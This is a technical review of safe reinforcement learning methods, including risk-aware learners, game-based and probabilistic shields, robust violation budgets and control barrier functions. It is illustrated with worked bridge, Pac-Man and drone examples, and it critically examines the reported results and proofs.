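1. Give every safe cell in view the value u_H = 1 and every other cell the value 0.
2. For each safe cell x, find the action with the lowest chance of keeping the robot safe, and set u_k(x) = min over a of Σ P_a(x, a, x′) u_{k+1}(x′). Repeat this H times, down to u₀.
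3. For each action a that the robot could take now, calculate U_H(s, a) = 1 − Σ P_a(s, a, s′) u₀(s′).

U_H(s, a) is the estimated probability of a violation if the robot takes action a now and then acts as dangerously as it can for H more steps. (The paper calls this the risk within H steps, but it covers H + 1, counting the first action.) The designer chooses a threshold, p_critical, before training. Any action whose estimated risk reaches the threshold is critical, and the robot must not take it. In the bridge experiment the threshold is 0.82.

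### Two learners in one robot

Hasanbeig and colleagues divide the work between a pessimistic and an optimistic learner. The pessimistic learner keeps the counts, calculates the risks and lists the permitted actions, with the least risky first. The optimistic learner is ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP, with the reward from the automaton. Among the first κ actions on the list, the robot takes the one with the highest value of

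Q(s, a) − r_p U_H(s, a),

where r_p sets the weight of the risk.

For example, suppose r_p is 1. A sideways step has a Q-value of 0.9 and an estimated risk of 0.91, while a forward step has a Q-value of 0.6 and an estimated risk of 0.06. The threshold of 0.82 rules out the sideways step, so the robot moves forward if that step's score of 0.54 is the highest among the remaining actions. The optimistic learner then makes the usual Q-learning update.

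The maximum in that update still covers all actions in the next state, including those the pessimistic learner would block there, and the update does not include the risk. Caution only limits which actions the learner can choose, which is possible because Q-learning is off-policy.

During training, the weighted risk can still keep the robot off the bridge, even though the list permits it. Suppose stepping onto the bridge has a Q-value of 0.40 and an estimated risk of 0.05, while waiting in front of it has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 and practically no risk. The scores are 0.35 for stepping onto the bridge and 0.36 for waiting, so the robot waits, whereas it would cross if it followed the highest Q-value.

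### How the padding grows

In a cell new to the robot, κ is 1 and H equals r_o, so the robot considers only the least risky action and looks as far ahead as it can see. As the robot visits the cell more often, κ rises until the robot considers every permitted action, and H falls to 1. Eventually the pessimistic learner blocks only the critical actions. The paper allows both quantities to change in steps but does not give the schedules used in its experiments.

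These schedules depend on the total number of visits to a cell, even if the robot took the same action every time. After 100 visits, the robot may therefore allow an action it has never tried there, based only on its prior belief.

The robot also looks fewer moves ahead as its model improves, because the horizon shrinks. With H = 1, the estimate covers two moves, so entering a chute looks perfectly safe even if the chute drops the robot over the edge three moves later.

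### A bridge one cell wide

A short calculation shows how much depends on the assumption about later actions. Suppose that the robot stands in the middle of a bridge one cell wide and that its estimates are accurate. If it steps forward or stays, it slips over one of the two edges with probability 0.06. If it deliberately steps sideways, it lands in an unsafe cell with probability 0.85 + 0.06 = 0.91, so its chance of remaining safe is only 0.09. For a step forward and the shortest horizon, H = 1, the paper's formula gives

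U₁ = 1 − 0.94 × 0.09 ≈ 0.92.

This is above the threshold of 0.82. No other action has a lower value, and a longer horizon only raises the estimate, so the robot has no permitted action. Neither the paper nor the chapter of Hasanbeig's thesis that presents the same method says what the robot should do in this case.

The estimate is so high because it is calculated for a robot that steps off the bridge at the next opportunity. If the robot instead takes the safest later action, the risk of walking forward is 0.06 over one step and 1 − 0.94² ≈ 0.12 over two. A threshold of 0.82 then blocks only a deliberate step over the edge.

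The original formula makes more sense on a bridge three cells wide. A robot on the centre line has to step sideways twice to fall deliberately, and for H = 2 a step forward has an estimated risk of 0.81, just below the threshold. In a cell at the edge, even stepping back to the centre has a value of 0.821, just above it. The formula would therefore keep the robot in the middle of the bridge. (This calculation treats cells beyond the robot's view as safe. The paper's definition gives them the value 0, as if they were unsafe, which would stop the robot from moving even on open ground until H falls to 1.)

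Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. When they assumed the worst about what an agent does in situations outside its current run, their shields permitted no more than a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk. The shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions when the researchers assumed the best.

### Fewer falls and fewer ghosts

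Hasanbeig and colleagues trained agents on the bridge task and on Pac-Man with four ghosts, both with and without the padding. The rates cover all 500 learning episodes on the bridge task and all 20,000 in Pac-Man.

| Task | Safe padding | Failed episodes | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | Off | 36.48% | 63.52% |
| Slippery grid | On | 0% | 100% |
| Pac-Man | Off | 52.69% | 47.31% |
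| Pac-Man | On | 10.77% | 89.23% |

On the grid, learning also converged sooner, after 170 episodes instead of 500. In Pac-Man, the padding prevented most failures, but the ghosts still caught Pac-Man about 2,150 times.

To get a perfect score on the grid, the robot must have had room to keep away from the edges of the bridge. On a bridge one cell wide, even if each crossing included only one step with a 6% risk, the probability of 500 crossings without a fall would be 0.94⁵⁰⁰, less than one in ten trillion. The padding can keep a robot away from avoidable dangers, but no filter can make a crossing safe if every route runs along an edge.

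The Pac-Man results are inconsistent. The agent without padding needed 80,000 episodes for its first win according to the text, but won 47.31% of 20,000 episodes, or about 9,460, according to the table. In an earlier paper by the same researchers, a learner without padding needed almost 80,000 episodes to find a stable winning policy, so the figure in the text may refer to that. Either way, it is not good evidence of a speed-up.

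### From estimates to beliefs

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) revises the method in three ways. When the robot looks ahead, it assumes it will take the safest actions later. It also accounts for uncertainty in its estimates and has a rule for when no action is safe enough. The revised method uses rewards and a set of unsafe states instead of an LTL formula, but a designer can add it to other reinforcement learning algorithms.

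The robot describes its uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. For each action in each cell, every possible outcome j has a positive number α_j that works like a count. With α₀ as the sum of these numbers, the probability of outcome j has

mean α_j / α₀ and variance α_j (α₀ − α_j) / (α₀² (α₀ + 1)).

Each time the robot observes an outcome, it adds 1 to the corresponding α. Suppose all five outcomes of a step start with α = 1, so each has a mean probability of 20%. After ten successful steps, the intended outcome has α = 11, and each of the four slips still has a mean probability of 1/15, or about 7%, so the robot can account for the risk of slipping before it has ever slipped. The 2020 method would estimate that risk at zero from the same ten steps.

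The robot uses these beliefs to calculate the mean and variance of each action's risk over the next m steps. It calculates the mean from the average transition probabilities, assuming that it takes the safest actions afterwards. It approximates the variance by combining the uncertainty of each transition probability with how strongly the risk depends on that probability, which it finds by differentiating the risk formula.

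### How sure does the robot have to be?

Two actions can have the same mean risk, one after a thousand tries and the other after three. To favour the one that it knows better, the robot uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and variance. For a confidence level C, the risk is at most

Φ = mean + √( variance × C / (1 − C) )

with probability at least C.

Suppose that a step on the bridge has a mean risk of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.02. For a single step, about 140 observations, including eight or nine falls, would give this much certainty. For C = 0.95, the square-root term is 0.02 × √19 ≈ 0.087, so the bound Φ is 0.06 + 0.087, or about 0.15. Lower confidence levels give lower bounds.

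| Required confidence C | Bound Φ |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.147 |
| 80% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.08 |
| 0% | 0.06 |

The robot may take an action if the risk Φ is no greater than a maximum acceptable risk Φ_max. The required confidence C starts high, and the robot lowers it towards 0 as it visits a cell more often. With a Φ_max of 0.1, it would first consider this step when C has fallen to 80%. In the 2020 method, the padding grows because the horizon shrinks and the list of actions gets longer, whereas this method keeps the horizon fixed and lowers the required confidence.

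If no action meets the limit, the robot enters what Mitta and colleagues call "safety mode" and takes the action with the lowest mean risk. With a Φ_max of 0.05, a robot that has slipped onto the narrow bridge keeps taking the least risky action until it is back in a cell where some action meets the limit.

The 95% is the robot's confidence that the true risk is within the bound, not the frequency with which it will avoid falling. If the prior is wrong or the approximate variance is too small, the true risk can exceed the bound more than 5% of the time. Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimated risk converges to the true risk, but their theorem requires the robot to try every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, so it doesn't cover a robot that permanently refuses some of those actions.

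### Why the better-informed robot fell more often

In their bridge experiment, Mitta and colleagues used a less slippery 20 by 20 grid, where the robot moves as intended 96% of the time. It can see two cells in every direction and looks two steps ahead. They compared three priors:

- The uniform prior gives each of the five outcomes a mean probability of 20%.
- The vague prior gives the intended outcome 75% and each slip 6.25%.
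- The accurate prior gives the intended outcome 96% and each slip 1%, which are the true values.

The table shows averages over ten runs. Episodes that are neither crossings nor falls ended at the limit of 400 steps.

| Learner | Maximum acceptable risk | Episodes | Crossings | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uniform prior | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
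| Vague prior | 33% | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| Vague prior | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate prior | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate prior | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | None | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

At the same limit of 1%, the robot with the accurate prior fell far more often than the one with the vague prior. The vague prior overestimates the chance of slipping, so that robot usually kept one cell further from the edge. The other robot correctly calculated that walking next to an unsafe cell carried a risk of about 1%, so it walked there and sometimes fell. Reducing the limit to 0.33% almost eliminated the falls. A wrong prior can therefore make a robot safer if it overestimates the risk, but a designer who doesn't know the true probabilities cannot be sure that it does.

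Four of the cautious learners in the table also learned faster than Q-learning, taking 150 to 300 episodes to reach a near-optimal policy in all ten runs. One of the four used the uniform prior with the 33% limit. With the same prior and the 1% limit, more than half of the runs still had no near-optimal policy after 1,500 episodes. Mitta and colleagues attribute the faster learning to longer episodes. Q-learning fell so often at first that it rarely reached the bridge, while a robot that avoids early falls sees more of the grid in each episode.

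The uniform prior fails at the 1% limit because it can leave the robot stuck in one cell. In a cell with one unsafe neighbour, counting only the next step, every action has an estimated risk of 20%. This is far above the limit, so the robot goes into safety mode and picks an action at random. If it picks "stay" and does stay, the estimated risk of staying falls to 1/6, or about 17%. Staying now has the lowest estimated risk, so the robot chooses it again on every later visit. In one run, a robot spent much of its time in a single cell, waiting for a slip to move it to another.

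The researchers also tested a smaller Pac-Man game with one ghost and about 4,000 states. With a horizon of two steps, the learner needed 311 episodes and failed in 77. With three steps, it needed 275 and failed in 68. Both failure rates are about 25% because the researchers stopped each run when the success rate exceeded 75%. With the longer horizon, the learner only reached that point sooner, and the difference could be due to chance because they tested a single agent for each setting. Q-learning never won in 1,500 episodes.

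### When caution hides the best policy

A cautious learner can find the best policy only if it allows the actions that policy needs. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that an optimal policy would never take the actions their method blocks permanently. Whether this is true depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 0.05, every step on the narrow bridge is critical, because its risk is 0.06 even when the safest actions follow. The robot then never starts across the bridge, although the best policy reaches the target in about four runs out of five. Hasanbeig and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold can change the final policy when safety and optimality conflict, and they illustrate this with a grid that offers two ways to satisfy the formula.

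The robot may also block an action by mistake and never find out. If its prior puts the risk of a step at 6.25% when the true risk is 1%, a limit of 5% prevents it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct the belief. In a version of the bridge experiment with nine possible moves, including diagonal ones, the robot with the vague prior made only 17.6 crossings in 500 episodes at a limit of 1%. Raising the limit to 33% increased crossings to 444.7, but also increased falls from 14.5 to 38.9. Mitta and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable, because an agent that has to stay safe while learning may not explore everything.

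Blocked actions can distort the values of permitted ones. Q-learning updates an action's value using the highest Q-value among all actions in the next cell, including blocked ones, and an action that the robot never takes keeps its initial Q-value. This is harmless if all values start at 0 and rewards are positive, but Hasanbeig and colleagues permit any finite starting value. If all values start at 1 and γ is 0.9, a cell with a permanently blocked action appears to be worth at least 1, so every move that leads there without a reward has a value of about 0.9 or more. This would draw the robot towards cells where it has to refuse an action.

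Limiting the risk of each decision also doesn't limit the total risk. With a one-step limit of 0.1, the robot may walk along the narrow bridge at a risk of 6% per step. A three-step crossing then fails about 17% of the time, so 500 crossings lead to about 85 falls, even though the robot obeys its limit at every step. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent that takes three successive actions, each with a risk of 10%, reaches a bad state with a probability of 27%. A designer who can accept a certain number of falls during training has to limit the total risk over all of training, not just the risk of each move.

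### Caution in newer methods

Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, return to LTL formulas. Their planner's state includes the robot's position, the automaton's state, and the robot's belief about the transition probabilities. Before each move, the planner simulates many possible futures and accounts for what the robot would learn from them. On a slippery 10 by 10 grid, with two goals to visit in order and an unsafe area to avoid, the planner converged after 75 episodes, compared with 125 for the model-free method.

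The cautious version adds one check. If the best action is too likely to lead directly to an unsafe cell, the robot takes the second-best action instead, without checking whether that action is any safer. The table gives the average number of violations up to each point in training.

| Training episodes | Violations with the check | Violations without the check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.23 | 8.14 |
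| 20 | 11.37 | 14.26 |
| 30 | 16.33 | 19.34 |
| 40 | 18.67 | 21.51 |

The total reduction in violations is about 13%, roughly as large as the spread that Hau and Abate report for each of the final figures. Almost all of it comes from episodes 11 to 20. In the first ten episodes, when a physical robot most needs protection, the check made no difference, presumably because the robot's model did not yet contain the dangers. After episode 20, both versions added violations at the same rate. The cautious robot satisfied the formula in more than 99% of tests after training, but it violated the formula almost 19 times during the 40 training episodes.

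Other recent methods aim for stronger guarantees. *ProSh* (2025) introduces a model-free method of the same name that needs no advance knowledge of the dynamics. The method was safe during training in the paper's experiments, which is encouraging for those environments but does not bound the risk in others.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) derives an error bound that, with probability at least 1 − δ, holds for all states and all time steps at once. In Mitta and colleagues' method, by contrast, the robot makes a separate judgement before every move. Even if each judgement had exactly a 95% chance of being correct, an average of 50 in 1,000 would be wrong. A bound that holds everywhere prevents such errors from adding up. It is also infinitely wide wherever the robot has no data from nearby states, so the robot never mistakes a lack of evidence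 for safety. The bound depends on assumptions about the environment.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) plan with sets of possible transition probabilities instead of single estimates. They learn these sets using existing sampling methods with PAC guarantees. A policy counts as safe only if it satisfies the LTL formula with the required probability under the worst values in the sets. After ten steps without a slip, a robot would therefore still have to plan for every slip probability in the set instead of assuming the probability is zero. The method still needs samples, and unless a simulator can supply them, the first steps onto the bridge are as risky as before.

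## What does a shield have to know in order to block unsafe actions?

A shield uses a model that exists before the agent takes its first step, whereas a cautious learner judges risk from its own experience, which is most limited at the start. The shield receives the agent's state, checks actions against the model and a safety formula, and blocks or replaces those that could lead to a violation. It doesn't depend on the policy, so a designer can combine it with almost any learning algorithm. How detailed the model must be depends on the guarantee. To rule out violations altogether, a shield needs only a list of the transitions that can occur. To keep the probability of a violation below a limit, it also needs the transition probabilities, or bounds on them.

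### A game against the environment

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their construction first translates a safety formula into a finite automaton that enters a final state as soon as the formula is violated. Büchi acceptance is unnecessary because every violation of a safety formula can be detected after finitely many steps.

Constructing a shield also requires an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what matters for safety. For a delivery robot, it might contain positions, walls and stairs, but not the value of the parcels. For every abstract state and action, the abstraction lists the possible next states without their probabilities.

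The abstraction and the automaton together form the board for a two-player game. In each round, the agent picks an action, and an opponent picks one of the possible next states. The opponent stands for everything the agent doesn't control. The agent loses if the automaton ever enters a final state. The winning region is the set of positions from which the agent can avoid losing forever, however the opponent plays. A computer finds it by elimination:

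1. Start with all positions in which no violation has occurred.
2. Remove every position where each action has at least one possible outcome outside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more positions drop out.

Suppose a robot moves along six cells that slope down to a pit in cell 6. It can move uphill or downhill, and it may slide on the lower cells.

| Cell | "Back" can lead to | "Forward" can lead to | Result |
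|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Stays |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stays |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 4 | Stays |
| 4 | 3 or 5 | 5 | Removed in round 2 |
| 5 | 4 or 6 | 6 | Removed in round 1 |

Cell 5 drops out first because both of its actions can end in the pit. Cell 4 drops out next because both of its actions can end in cell 5. Cell 3 stays because going back leads only to cells 2 and 3. The shield for the winning region {1, 2, 3} blocks only one action, going forward from cell 3, even though cell 4 itself is harmless.

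A robot that starts in the winning region and takes only permitted actions can never leave that region. The shield also blocks only the actions it must, because from cell 4 an opponent can force the robot into the pit. Heck and colleagues restate this result as a theorem: if the permitted probability of a violation is zero, the shield makes every policy safe and leaves already safe policies unchanged.

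The winning region is the same whether the slide from cell 5 into the pit happens half the time or once in a million attempts. Ignoring these probabilities makes the shield easy to build but often far too strict. On the slippery 20 by 20 grid from earlier sections, a slip can take the robot to any adjacent cell, so an opponent who controls the slips can move it to an unsafe cell from anywhere except the target, and the winning region contains no cell to start from. Heck and colleagues use a version of the classical shield that permits only the actions with the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state. On this grid, the robot can then take only the safest way to the target, because it eventually slips into an unsafe cell if it stays away from the target.

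The shield's guarantee depends on the abstraction. If the designer overlooks the slide from cell 4 to cell 5, cell 4 stays in the winning region and the shield lets the robot enter it. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) states that designers often build the abstraction from a pessimistic view of the environment, and that classical shields are therefore practical only for known environments or simple safety rules.

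### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace the choice if necessary. Heck and colleagues show how to convert between the two designs. To turn a correcting shield into a list, they include every action that the shield would leave unchanged. To turn a list into a correcting shield, the designer also has to specify what replaces a forbidden action. Heck and colleagues set the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and rescale the rest. For example, if the shield forbids going forward from cell 3, an agent that would go forward with probability 0.7 and back with probability 0.3 goes back with certainty.

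When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer must choose which action the learner updates. Goodall and Belardinelli criticise an earlier method, Recovery RL, for crediting the proposed action with whatever the replacement achieves. The agent may then keep proposing the unsafe action because it seems to work. In their own method, the rejected action receives a value of 0 and the executed action receives the usual update. This requires non-negative rewards, since otherwise a value of 0 could make the rejected action look like the best one.

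### Deadlines for liveness

A shield prevents the step at which a violation would happen, but no single step violates a liveness property such as `G F charge`. If a robot can always reach its charger, a shield that blocks only the actions that make the property impossible to satisfy would let the robot wait at every step, so it might never charge.

Adding a deadline solves this by making the requirement a safety property. Suppose the robot has to charge at least once every 10 steps and its moves never fail. The position in the game now includes the number of steps left. If the charger is 4 steps away, the shield permits any action when 9 steps are left, but only moves towards the charger when 4 are left.

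A rule with a longer deadline needs a larger automaton. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, Goodall and Belardinelli require the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The automaton for this rule has 31 states.

### One percent a hundred times

A classical shield blocks any action with an avoidable chance of a later violation, however small. In 2020 Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed a probabilistic shield that tolerates some risk. As Heck and colleagues describe it, the shield compares two numbers. V_min(s) is the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state from s. Q_min(s, a) is the same probability if the agent takes action a first and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits a if

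δ × Q_min(s, a) ≤ V_min(s).

With δ = 0.5, the shield permits actions with up to twice the lowest achievable risk. If the lowest risk is 10%, the limit is 20%. If the lowest risk is zero, the shield permits only risk-free actions, for any positive δ. Heck and colleagues therefore also test an additive version, which permits a fixed amount of extra risk.

Both versions judge each action as if the agent were going to behave perfectly from then on, so small risks can add up, as they did for the cautious learner. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge for 100 steps. At each step it can move slowly without any risk or quickly with a 1% chance of falling, and the additive shield permits 1% of extra risk. Every quick step passes the test, because the robot could walk slowly afterwards. But a robot that always moves quickly falls with probability

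1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

After 500 such steps, the total risk is above 99%. To limit it to 1% over 100 steps, the designer could permit a risk of only about 0.01% per step.

### One run and all the others

A better shield would limit the total risk directly, so that every shielded policy reaches a bad state with probability at most ν. Ideally, it would also leave unchanged every policy that already meets this limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for any ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment where no shield can do both.

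Their proof amounts to the following example. A coin toss sends a robot to a north or south platform, where it can either stay, which is safe, or jump, which is always fatal. The limit on the probability of death is 50%. A policy that jumps only in the north or only in the south is acceptable, since it dies in half of all runs, but one that jumps on both platforms always dies. When the robot is about to jump in the north, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the south. The shield must therefore either permit jumping on both platforms, which is unsafe, or block it on at least one, which interferes with an acceptable policy.

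A shield must therefore assume something about the runs that did not happen. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in them. It keeps a running total of the risk the agent has taken:

Σ Pr(history up to step k) × [Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k)],

where d_k is the agent's choice at step k, and it steps in when the total would exceed ν − V_min(s₀). Jumping in the north adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, exactly the limit, so the shield permits it. By the same calculation it permits jumping in the south, and the robot always dies. The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in the other runs and blocks both jumps. By the fourth theorem in the paper, the optimistic shield never interferes with an acceptable policy but guarantees only that each single run looks like a run of some acceptable policy. The pessimistic shield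 guarantees the limit but may block a choice whenever the agent's behaviour so far is compatible with some unacceptable policy.

Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They stay within the limit but cannot permit any additional policy without exceeding it. In the example, a shield can permit jumping in the north with probability up to p and in the south with probability up to 1 − p, so the total risk is at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Each p from 0 to 1 gives a different saturated shield. Heck and colleagues prove that at least one saturated shield exists for every finite MDP and every limit, but their proof does not give an algorithm for finding one.

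One algorithm approximates a saturated shield step by step. It starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then goes through recorded choices, each with the history that led to it, and permits a choice if even the most dangerous policy allowed by the enlarged shield stays within the limit. At every point, the shield agrees with some saturated shield on all the choices examined so far. The order matters, because permitting the jump in the north early on uses up risk that would have been available in the south.

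The same procedure can run while the agent acts, as long as the shield is updated only between episodes. If the shield changed during an episode, it would permit the first jump the robot encountered. That jump would be in the north in half of all runs and in the south in the other half, so the robot would always die. Updating between episodes avoids this, but the shield blocks each new risky choice the first time the agent tries it.

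The next table shows results for a drone-delivery task with a limit of 20%. The agent was trained only for reward and crashed in 24% of runs without a shield.

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of the agent's actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| Additive | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from recorded choices | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Updated between episodes | 16.0% | 53.8% |
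| Built from recorded choices, ignoring history | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The additive shield had no effect in this case. On many of the test models, it either behaved like the classical shield or had no effect. The shield built from recorded choices let this agent reach the full 20% limit, so a designer should not set the limit higher than is acceptable. All of these shields need the exact transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually lacks.

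### Worst-case probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each exact probability with an interval estimated from samples. Suppose a robot has tried a step on the narrow bridge 100 times and fallen 6 times. The Clopper-Pearson method, which the paper uses, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2% to 12.6% for the risk. A shield has to plan for 12.6%, which makes the risk of three such steps 33%. With 600 falls in 10,000 tries, the upper end is about 6.5%, and the risk of three steps is 18%. If the safety formula may fail in at most 25% of runs, the shield can permit the crossing only with the larger sample. (In practice the intervals are wider, because they all have to be correct at once.)

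The shield limits the total risk with a violation budget. At the start, the budget is p, the permitted probability of violating the formula. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to every possible next state. The shield accepts this if two conditions hold:

- Each next state receives at least β, an upper bound on the probability of a violation from there if the agent acts as safely as possible.
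- The expected next budget, under the worst transition probabilities in the intervals, is no larger than the current budget.

On the platforms, p is 0.5. Before the coin toss, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the north and 0 to the south, and then jump if it lands in the north. It can also do the reverse, or assign 0.5 to each. The shield blocks assigning 1 to both, because the expected budget would be 1, which exceeds p. Suppose instead that the probability of landing in the north is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A budget of 1 for the north would then have a worst-case expectation of 0.6, which also exceeds p. The agent can assign the north at most 5/6, so it can jump there with probability at most 5/6.

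The agent declares in advance how it will divide the risk, so the shield no longer needs assumptions about what would have happened in other runs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can therefore prove two properties that the shields of Heck and colleagues cannot have together. First, every policy that obeys the shield satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − p for all transition probabilities in the intervals. Second, for every policy that is safe in this worst-case sense, some policy that obeys the shield earns almost the same return. If β is exact, the returns can be equal.

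If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the safety guarantee also holds in the real environment. Samples alone cannot establish that they do, so the method needs an assumption familiar from PAC learning, which is that either the possible transitions or the smallest nonzero transition probability, p_min, is known. If only p_min is known, the learner adds up the lower ends of the intervals for the outcomes it has seen. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, so no other outcome is possible.

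The experiments covered media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 simulated samples for each state-action pair. The robust shields met the required satisfaction probability throughout. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact earned high rewards but often missed the required probability with small and medium samples. The robust shields earned less at first, but their return approached that of a shield with the true probabilities as the samples grew. On a slippery version of Pac-Man with few samples, the intervals were too wide for any shield to guarantee the required probability. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a violation rate of a few percent.

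### A backup policy

Goodall and Belardinelli's method, also called RECREG, trains a task policy to pursue reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of a violation, both on the product of the environment and the automaton. When the task policy proposes an action at step t, the shield calculates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and follows the backup policy afterwards. If this probability is below a limit ε_t, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

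To keep the total risk below ε, the step limits have to add up to no more than ε. For episodes of T steps, the designer can use ε/T, so a total of 5% over 100 steps leaves 0.05% per step. For endless tasks, the paper suggests

ε_t = 6ε / (π² (t + 1)²).

The first step then receives 61% of the total, the tenth 0.6% and the hundredth 0.006%, so the shield soon becomes very strict.

The paper's first theorem states that the total risk stays below ε if the backup policy's own risk at the start is below ε. The proof doesn't account for that risk correctly. Suppose ε is 10% and an episode has two steps, each with a limit of 5%. Whatever the robot does first, it has an 8% chance of falling, and if it doesn't fall, it reaches firm ground. The backup policy's risk is 8%, which satisfies the theorem's condition. The shield rejects the first proposal because its risk is above 5%, and uses the backup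 action, which has the same 8% risk. On firm ground, the task policy proposes an action with a 4% risk, and the shield accepts it. The total risk is 1 − 0.92 × 0.96, or 11.7%. The guarantee holds if the step limits and the backup policy's initial risk add up to no more than ε. The error makes no difference if the backup policy is perfectly safe.

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how they calculate the risk. The exact mode uses known transition probabilities, so its guarantee applies from the first episode. The model-based mode estimates the probabilities, and its guarantee begins only after the agent has visited every state-action pair on the order of

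(H*/ε′)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ)

times. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε′ is the error allowed in a risk estimate, and H* is the number of steps within which any serious danger shows up. With 400 states, H* = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, the first two factors alone come to 400 million visits per pair. The model-free mode learns the risk values directly and has a guarantee only in the limit. Both learning modes can therefore permit unsafe actions early in training.

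Goodall and Belardinelli compared two modes with other learners in small environments. Both modes reached the required safety probability in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in the larger state spaces. They also compared the exact mode with ProbShield, which uses violation budgets and which they had developed earlier with Hamel-De le Court.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: return | RECREG: safety | ProbShield: return | ProbShield: safety |
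|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4 | 95.1% | −26.0 | 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.93 | 97.8% |
| Colour bomb grid | 99% | 26.3 | 99.7% | 19.0 | 98.5% |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.966 | 99.3% |

The two values below the requirement are within about one reported standard error or deviation of it. In theory, ProbShield can preserve the best safe policy, while RECREG's step limits may exclude it. But RECREG earned more reward in all four environments. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's budgets, which add so many choices that learning becomes harder.

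The Seaquest version replaced the tables with neural networks and a learned model of the game. It obtained more reward than two other safety methods and had a low violation rate, but its guarantee depends on how accurate the learned model is.

### A promise for every episode

*Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) addresses tasks that an agent must complete in every training episode, including the first. In its example, a drone must make a pick-up and a delivery within each episode and earns rewards for monitoring valuable areas in the remaining time. The temporal-logic formula has a deadline, so it can require the drone to reach places as well as avoid them.

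The learner's state combines the drone's position, the automaton's state and the time. For each action, the designer has to know which outcomes are possible and which of them have a probability of at least 1 − ε. If "up" succeeds 90% of the time, the designer only needs to know that it succeeds at least 70% of the time. The algorithm uses this information to calculate a lower bound on the probability of completing the task in the remaining time. The drone explores as long as the bound for the next state is at least the desired probability. Otherwise it takes the action that brings it closest to completing the task.

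In a simplified example, suppose the drone is 3 moves from completing its delivery, each move succeeds with a probability of at least 0.7, and a failed move leaves the drone where it is. Its probability of finishing is at least 93% with 6 steps left and at least 84% with 5. If the desired probability is 90%, a drone with 7 steps left can spend one hovering over a valuable area but then has to set off. It cannot use that step to fly one cell further away, because it would then need 4 successes in 6 tries, and the probability of that could be as low as 74%. If the true success rate is 0.9, the drone leaves earlier than necessary and loses some reward.

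A guarantee of 90% per episode still permits about 100 failures in 1,000 episodes. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) point out in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* that the approach in this paper and two later ones in the same line is also limited to discrete states.

### Barrier functions

For a robot with continuous positions and speeds, a control barrier function can do the work of a winning region. It is a function h of the robot's state that is at least 0 exactly where the robot is safe. The controller has to make sure that

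dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

at all times, where γ is a positive constant rather than a discount factor. The closer h is to 0, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. If h is the distance to a wall in metres and γ is 0.5 per second, the robot can approach at up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, and at up to 0.1 metres per second from 20 centimetres away. When the learned policy asks for 1.5 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, the controller makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition, in this case 0.5 metres per second.

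Xiao Li and Calin Belta combined barrier functions with temporal logic in 2019. According to Yüksel and colleagues, the formula shaped the rewards in that work, the barrier functions enforced only the safety part during training, and the logic had no explicit time windows.

Yüksel and colleagues use signal temporal logic and enforce the whole task, including visits to moving targets whose routes are unknown. Their barrier function measures spare time. For a single target, it is

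b = time left − (distance + target's top speed × time left) / (robot's top speed − largest disturbance).

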